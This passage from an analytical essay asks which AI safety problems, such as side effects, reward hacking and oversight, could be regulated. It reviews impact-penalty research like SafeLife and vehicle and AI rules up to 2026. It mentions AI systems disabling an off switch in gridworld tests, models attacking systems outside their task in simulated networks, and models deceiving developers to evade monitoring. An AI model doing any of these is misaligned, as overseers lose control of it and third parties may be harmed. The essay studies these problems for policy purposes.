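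The numerator measures how much the action changes the system's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. The denominator is the total ability the system would have if it did nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing, and breaking the vase reduces one of them to 0. The fraction is 10/20, so $\lambda$ must exceed 4 to make the penalty greater than 2. If the designer adds eight more goals, each also worth 10 and unrelated to the vase, the fraction falls to 10/100 and $\lambda$ must exceed 20.

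The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty that counted only losses would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds. In four of them, the system had to reach a goal without pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch or stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a belt without putting it back. An ordinary learning algorithm passed two tests, relative reachability passed three, and the full version of the method passed all five. A version that learned without a model of its environment failed the off-switch test. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough, which suggests that very different goals often depend on the same things.

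The full version had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. The result also depended on the weight $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was too low, side effects returned, and when it was above 1, the system never went to the goal. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high weight and lower it until the system does something useful. They describe $\lambda$ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward might be, and an inspector has no way to measure that belief.

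### SafeLife

In December 2019, Wainwright and Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit research organisation, published a much harder test in *SafeLife 1.0*. Each level is a 26-by-26 grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. One careless change can therefore spread across the grid.

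The system earns points for building patterns in marked areas or removing red ones, and then leaves through an exit. Green patterns don't affect its points. The side-effect score compares the green cells after the system has acted with those in a copy of the level where it did nothing. Because some levels are random or chaotic, the score uses averages over 1,000 further steps. It measures the least effort needed to turn one arrangement into the other, so it is zero if the system disturbs nothing green, low if a pattern has moved slightly, and higher if one has been destroyed.

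Each type has 100 fixed levels, and the software can generate similar ones for training. Wainwright and Eckersley trained systems with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The systems became competent within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the systems learned to concentrate on the task, but then stopped falling.

A penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state improved safety somewhat in static levels, but safety was still quite poor at the best setting. With larger penalties, the systems tended to do nothing. In levels with objects that randomly create new cells, the penalty made it worthwhile to destroy those objects, as Amodei and colleagues had predicted for comparisons with the initial state.

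Attainable utility preservation did better the following year. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, and compared the results with PPO without a penalty:

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
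| Building patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building patterns near random growth | 111% | 39% |
| Removing patterns | About the same | About 75% |

These are good results for a method that had no information about green cells, but they vary widely between tasks. Turner and colleagues also tested each system in the same levels it had trained on. When they raised the weight far enough, the system stopped moving.

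SafeLife, like *AI Safety Gridworlds*, lets any laboratory compute a numerical score, but only because its designers decided what matters, in this case the green cells. They call their measure somewhat ad hoc and leave aside the harder questions of causality and moral responsibility. They also warn developers not to train on the score.

### What a regulator would have had to decide

To turn one of these measures into a rule, a regulator would have had to make three decisions for every kind of product:

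- The description of states. Somebody has to decide which features of a home count, and in how much detail. A description that leaves out the cat gives the same score whether or not the robot hurts it.
- The baseline. Doing nothing is harmless for a vacuum cleaner but not for a car on a bend or a robot holding a patient. A regulator could specify a safe fallback for each product, as aviation engineers do for drones, but not one that works for all of them.
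- The weight. This depends on the reward, the description and the auxiliary goals. Two manufacturers could use the same number and get very different robots.

A regulator could instead have limited the final score and let the firm choose the weight, but it would have needed evidence that a score of 10, for example, is acceptable and 20 is not. Nobody had connected any of these scores with property damage or injuries outside a simulation.

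Later work has made the weight easier to set. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A regulator could understand such a limit much more easily than a value of $\lambda$, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

### Is this simply the designer's job?

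A regulator may not need a general measure of side effects. A robot that breaks vases is badly designed, and product law already makes its manufacturer pay. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers the suggestion that each designer should include side effects in the objective, but replies that side effects are often similar across very different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so one solution might serve many designers. This is a good argument for research, but it does not show that product law is inadequate.

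Under product law, a court can judge a broken vase without a formula for measuring side effects, and the risk of paying damages gives the manufacturer a reason to look for harms that no regulator has thought of. The law may work well for a serious injury with an obvious cause.

Product liability works less well for small or widespread harms. The 1985 directive covered damage to property only above 500 euros. If a robot model broke a 40-euro vase in each of 100,000 homes, the damage would total 4 million euros, but no customer would have a claim under the directive. The directive also allowed a defence, which most member states kept, for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. A manufacturer might have used this defence for the side effects that were hardest to foresee.

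It can also be hard to decide who should pay. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, point out that the owner, operator, manufacturer and designer may all have contributed to an accident. They describe a proposal by legal scholar Anat Lior for cases such as a security robot injuring a child in a shopping centre. Under it, a court would look for the party that created an excessive risk compared with any risk the victim created. Courts could probably settle such cases, but the line of cars on cruise control is more difficult. If the cars come from six manufacturers and the last car crashes, each manufacturer can say that its own car added only 10%.

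Product law is therefore a useful supplement, but it does not give an inspector a requirement to check before the product goes on sale.

### Counting actions outside the task

Side effects are easier to count when AI systems work on computers, because software can record everything they do. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported how often OpenAI models in simulated networks attacked systems outside the scope of their task without being asked. A newer model did so in a much larger share of runs than an earlier one.

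These counts measure one named harm, crossing a boundary that the testers have drawn. They are reasonably repeatable if another laboratory uses the same simulation, instructions and safeguards, and a regulator could require developers to report them. But they omit harm within the boundary. If an agent deletes a customer's only backup while tidying a folder it has permission to use, the deletion isn't counted. The counts also treat a harmless connection to the wrong computer the same as a destructive attack, unless the testers grade each action by hand.

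### Which side effects a regulator could have limited in 2019

Before 2020, regulators could already limit specific side effects that they had a way to measure, such as exhaust emissions or the force of a robot's contact with a worker. Braking that gets harder from each car to the next in a line was partly ready for regulation. A regulator could have driven several cars in a line on a test track and required each to brake no harder than the one ahead. It would still have needed evidence that this limit prevented crashes, since drivers might have coped with the harder braking.

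Unlisted side effects were not ready to be regulated. An outsider could often recognise one after it had happened, and could usually identify the manufacturer, but there was no metric that applied outside a simulation, no basis for a threshold and no accepted test. A regulator could have required an impact assessment with public comments, which is more useful than a plan that nobody outside the firm reads. But the regulator could not have checked whether the finished product would avoid harms that the assessment had missed.

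The best available test would have been a practical version of an experiment that Amodei and colleagues suggested, in which a system faces a different set of random obstacles each time. An inspector could have furnished a test flat with objects the manufacturer did not know about, let the robot clean it and counted the breakages. The limit could have been based on a human cleaner's record. This would have been a sensible rule for household robots, but it would only have added breakage to the list of named harms. The inspector would have missed other side effects, such as the robot letting a cat out, unless the test had been designed to include them.

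## Whether later rules followed the same order

Inspectors can do a lot even if they can test only for named harms, and several governments wrote such tests after 2019. If a problem's readiness for regulation affected when it was regulated, checkable requirements should have come first for familiar road hazards, limits on movement and drivers' attention, and later or not at all for reward hacking, unlisted side effects and scalable oversight. The rules adopted by October 2026 mostly follow that order. It is harder to say why, because nearly all the rules that set numerical requirements concern cars.

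### Lane keeping on motorways

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that steer a car and control its speed on motorways without the driver having to watch the road. The vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes these rules. According to UN treaty records, the regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. It binds any manufacturer that wants approval for such a system in a country that applies it. At first it allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h.

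The regulation contains a performance rule for a familiar hazard, a slower car that cuts in. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, in seconds, satisfies

$$TTC > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs $v_{rel}^2/12$ metres to lose that difference, which corresponds to a time to collision of $v_{rel}/12$ seconds. The other 0.35 seconds give the brakes time to respond. For example, if the automated car is 36 km/h faster, it must avoid any car that cuts in more than about 12 metres ahead, provided the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

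For other critical situations, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. An annex provides models of such a driver as guidance. In one model, the driver takes 0.75 seconds to react and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. Any collision this driver could have prevented counts as preventable. The software for this model is public, so two laboratories can classify the same collisions in the same way.

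The regulation also sets time limits for human supervision. The system must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system may start stopping the car 10 seconds later. These periods are long, but the system has to handle emergencies itself during them.

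The regulation treats side effects unevenly. In an ordinary lane change, the car must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. The regulation also defines string instability, the build-up of braking along a line of cars, but requires only "strategies aiming to address significant string instability" and sets no numerical limit.

If the system continues to learn, the manufacturer must document how it processes the data. The regulation does not limit which actions such a system may try, and it has no provision on reward hacking.

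### Driverless vehicles in Europe

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is binding on manufacturers that seek EU approval for driverless vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes. It requires them to declare an operational design domain that an authority can test, which a regulator could already have required in 2019. The vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, darkness and missing lane markings, and stop safely when it reaches the limits of its domain. The regulation's definition of "operational safety" covers much the same hazards as SOTIF.

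At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian crossing in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The cut-in formula is slightly stricter than the UN's, using 0.25 seconds instead of 0.35 for most vehicles, and it applies in any weather.

The Commission had more difficulty with overall risk. In a footnote, it suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation ($10^{-7}$ per hour). Under SOTIF's stopping rule, a firm would need about 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence, which would take a fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night 34 years. The Commission calls the figure indicative and lets manufacturers use another measure if they can justify it. The authority therefore has to rely on the manufacturer's evidence, spot checks, an audited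 safety management system and reports from vehicles in use. The Commission has amended the regulation since 2022.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver control assistance systems, covers cars that still need a supervising driver. It requires the car to warn the driver after no more than five seconds of looking away. In 2019, regulators had no such limit for the supervisor of an automated car.

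### Voluntary standards for vehicles

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in April 2020, is a voluntary standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. An independent assessor checks the argument. The standard covers training data and changes in the environment, but the firm chooses the safety indicators and their limits.

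ISO turned its SOTIF specification into a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. The new edition covers all levels of driving automation and adds a phase for monitoring cars in use. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including how firms choose, check and maintain their data. Both remain voluntary and let firms set their own numerical thresholds.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI, briefly discusses reward hacking and safe exploration. But it is a technical report, a type of ISO document that gives information and sets no requirements for firms to comply with.

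### The UN's global regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted nearly identical texts on fully autonomous driving under two treaties. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations of this kind. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, does not provide for this.

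The version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in October 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object within six months of 30 July 2026. UN officials expected it to take effect in January 2027.

The draft global regulation on automated driving systems came six years after the lane-keeping rule but does not contain more numerical requirements. It is built on a safety case, with no single performance metric, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the general benchmark is again a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must also test in simulation, on tracks and on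 real roads, and monitor their vehicles after sale, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises.

This fits the idea that readiness depends on the product. UNECE could write a formula for a car cutting in on a motorway, but not one for everything a driverless car may meet in any city. A safety case would also be hard to turn into a US federal standard, because those standards must be "stated in objective terms". According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China is writing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, so some numerical requirements may return at national level.

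The session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) also record a small dispute about side effects during the drafting. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. Regulators had to decide explicitly whose harm counts, even for a product as well understood as a car.

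### Machines that continue to learn

The clearest later rule on safe exploration is in the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to apply from January 2027. If a machine's behaviour continues to evolve, its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. Inspectors could already have tested such a limit in 2019, and the regulation makes it legally binding for machines that learn. The regulation sets no universal distance or force, because each manufacturer defines the space. In 2025, ISO also added its force limits for collaborative robots to ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots.

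### The EU's AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers AI in general. Its strictest duties for products and services apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Cars stay largely under separate vehicle-approval rules.

Article 9 requires a risk management process for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they choose in advance. Recital 155, on monitoring after sale, includes serious damage to property or the environment among the incidents that developers must report. A regulator would therefore hear about a serious side effect after it happened, but probably wouldn't hear about minor damage such as a broken vase.

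Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The Act sets no rate at which supervisors must catch errors. The article's only numerical requirement is that two people generally have to confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it.

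Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses distributional shift by requiring an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions. Article 10 adds that the data must reflect the setting in which people will use the system. But the Act sets no limit on how much performance may fall when conditions change.

Article 15 is also the part of the Act that comes closest to addressing reward hacking. If a system continues to learn after sale, its developer must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Suppose a system chooses which applicants get an interview and then learns from who was hired. The applicants it rejects can't be hired, so the data it learns from can't show that rejecting them was a mistake. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists feedback loops like this among six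 causes of reward hacking. But Article 15 addresses feedback loops only as a source of bias, and the Act has no rule against a system scoring well in a way that defeats its designer's purpose.

The Act does little about exploration before sale. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. For many high-risk systems, Article 60 limits such tests to six months, extendable once by another six, and requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Compliance with these limits can be checked, but they don't specify which actions are too dangerous for the system to try.

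European standards were meant to supply much of the missing detail. A developer who follows a harmonised standard, written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's official journal, is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The Commission had asked for standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission gave this delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated 8 July 2026, made the postponement law. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

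### Rules for the largest models

The Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. This threshold is easy to check and determines which developers have extra duties, but it does not measure how safely a model behaves.

Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet those duties. Its safety chapter covers loss of control along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk and say which they would accept, so they set their own thresholds, much as car makers do under SOTIF.

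California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This requirement addresses a failure of oversight, but it depends on someone noticing the deception. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has a 72-hour reporting deadline.

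None of these rules sets a maximum for how often a model may cheat or act outside its task, although developers and testers can now count both.

### The rules by problem

Few of the rules use the terms from 2016, so the table lists the problems that each one comes closest to addressing.

| Rule | Legal force in October 2026 | Problems addressed | Metric or threshold | Result or process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
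| UL 4600 (2020) | Voluntary | Distributional shift | Set by the firm | Process |
| UN Regulation 157 (in force 2021) | Binding for approval | Shift, oversight, named side effects | Seconds, metres and braking limits | Both |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Voluntary | Shift, driver misuse | Set by the firm | Process |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for approval | Shift, named side effects | Collision limits, indicative death rate | Both |
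| EU Machinery Regulation (2023) | Due to apply from January 2027 | Exploration | Space defined by the firm | Mostly result |
| UN Regulation 171 (2024) | Binding for approval | Oversight | Seconds of inattention | Both |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Voluntary | Shift | Set by the firm | Process |
| EU AI Act (2024), high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 | Oversight, shift, feedback loops, real-world trials | Mostly set by the firm | Mostly process |
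| EU code of practice (2025) | Voluntary | Oversight | Risk levels set by the firm | Process |
| California and New York laws (2025) | In force in California, January 2027 in New York | Oversight | Reporting deadlines only | Process |
| UN Regulation 185 (2026) | Awaiting entry into force | Shift | Careful human driver | Mostly process |

Legislators regulated some problems before they were ready for regulation. The AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of systems for which nobody has a general test of whether oversight works. Readiness therefore better predicts whether a rule includes numerical limits than whether a government writes the rule at all. There is still no general limit on reward hacking or unlisted side effects that an inspector could apply to a finished product.

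### Other explanations for the order

Cars might have been regulated first because they already had regulators. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada's representative traced the 2026 rules to UN groups on transport systems and automatic steering from about a decade earlier. Officials who already approve brakes and steering can add rules on automation more easily than a new AI authority can write them from scratch.

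A fairer comparison is therefore within Regulation 157, where the regulator, industry and product are the same. The regulation sets numerical requirements for known road hazards and driver availability, requires documentation of continued learning, and has no requirement for reward hacking. This favours readiness as an explanation. String instability is less clear, because researchers could already measure it in 2019, yet the regulation sets no limit. UNECE may have lacked evidence for a threshold, or manufacturers may have resisted one. Manufacturers were involved in such details, since industry groups commented on proposed deceleration thresholds in January 2020, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*.

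Widely reported deaths may also have influenced the later rules. The Tempe crash was known around the world, and the EU's 2022 rule lists pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, a case Uber's system had left out, among the events to consider. But a careful engineer would have listed that case even without the crash. Regulation 157 seems an unlikely response to the crash, because it allows systems to operate only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists.

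Industry interest explains the timing better. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA and CLEPA, the associations of car makers and parts suppliers, were submitting text for the lane-keeping rule by January 2019. In countries with type approval, a manufacturer may be unable to sell an automated system until there is a rule for approving it. A company selling a chatbot needed no such approval, so it had less reason to ask for a rule. But firms also prefer requirements they know how to test, so industry interest and readiness would often lead to rules in the same order.

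Regulation 157 was partly drafted before the end of 2019, so it is not an independent test of what was ready by then. Anyone who judges 2019 from 2026 also knows which rules came later, and may find the successful ones more obvious than they were at the time.

The systems also differ. A lane-keeping system performs one task on one type of road, and its failures cause collisions that police already record. The AI Act has to cover recruitment, credit and border control in the same few articles. The car rule may have more numbers because motorway driving is easier to specify, whichever of the five problems is involved. According to GlobalAutoRegs, even the UN vehicle forum's group on AI was still compiling literature and definitions in the second half of 2026.

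Eleven rows in a table are too few to separate these causes, and the rules are not independent of one another, since the Commission's driverless rule, for example, takes its lane-change parameters from Regulation 157. Better evidence would be a record of officials considering a limit on reward hacking or string instability and dropping it because no test existed. The March 2026 session report comes close. In it, Japan's representative explained that the new UN drafts rely more on safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, but the report does not record the reason for this.
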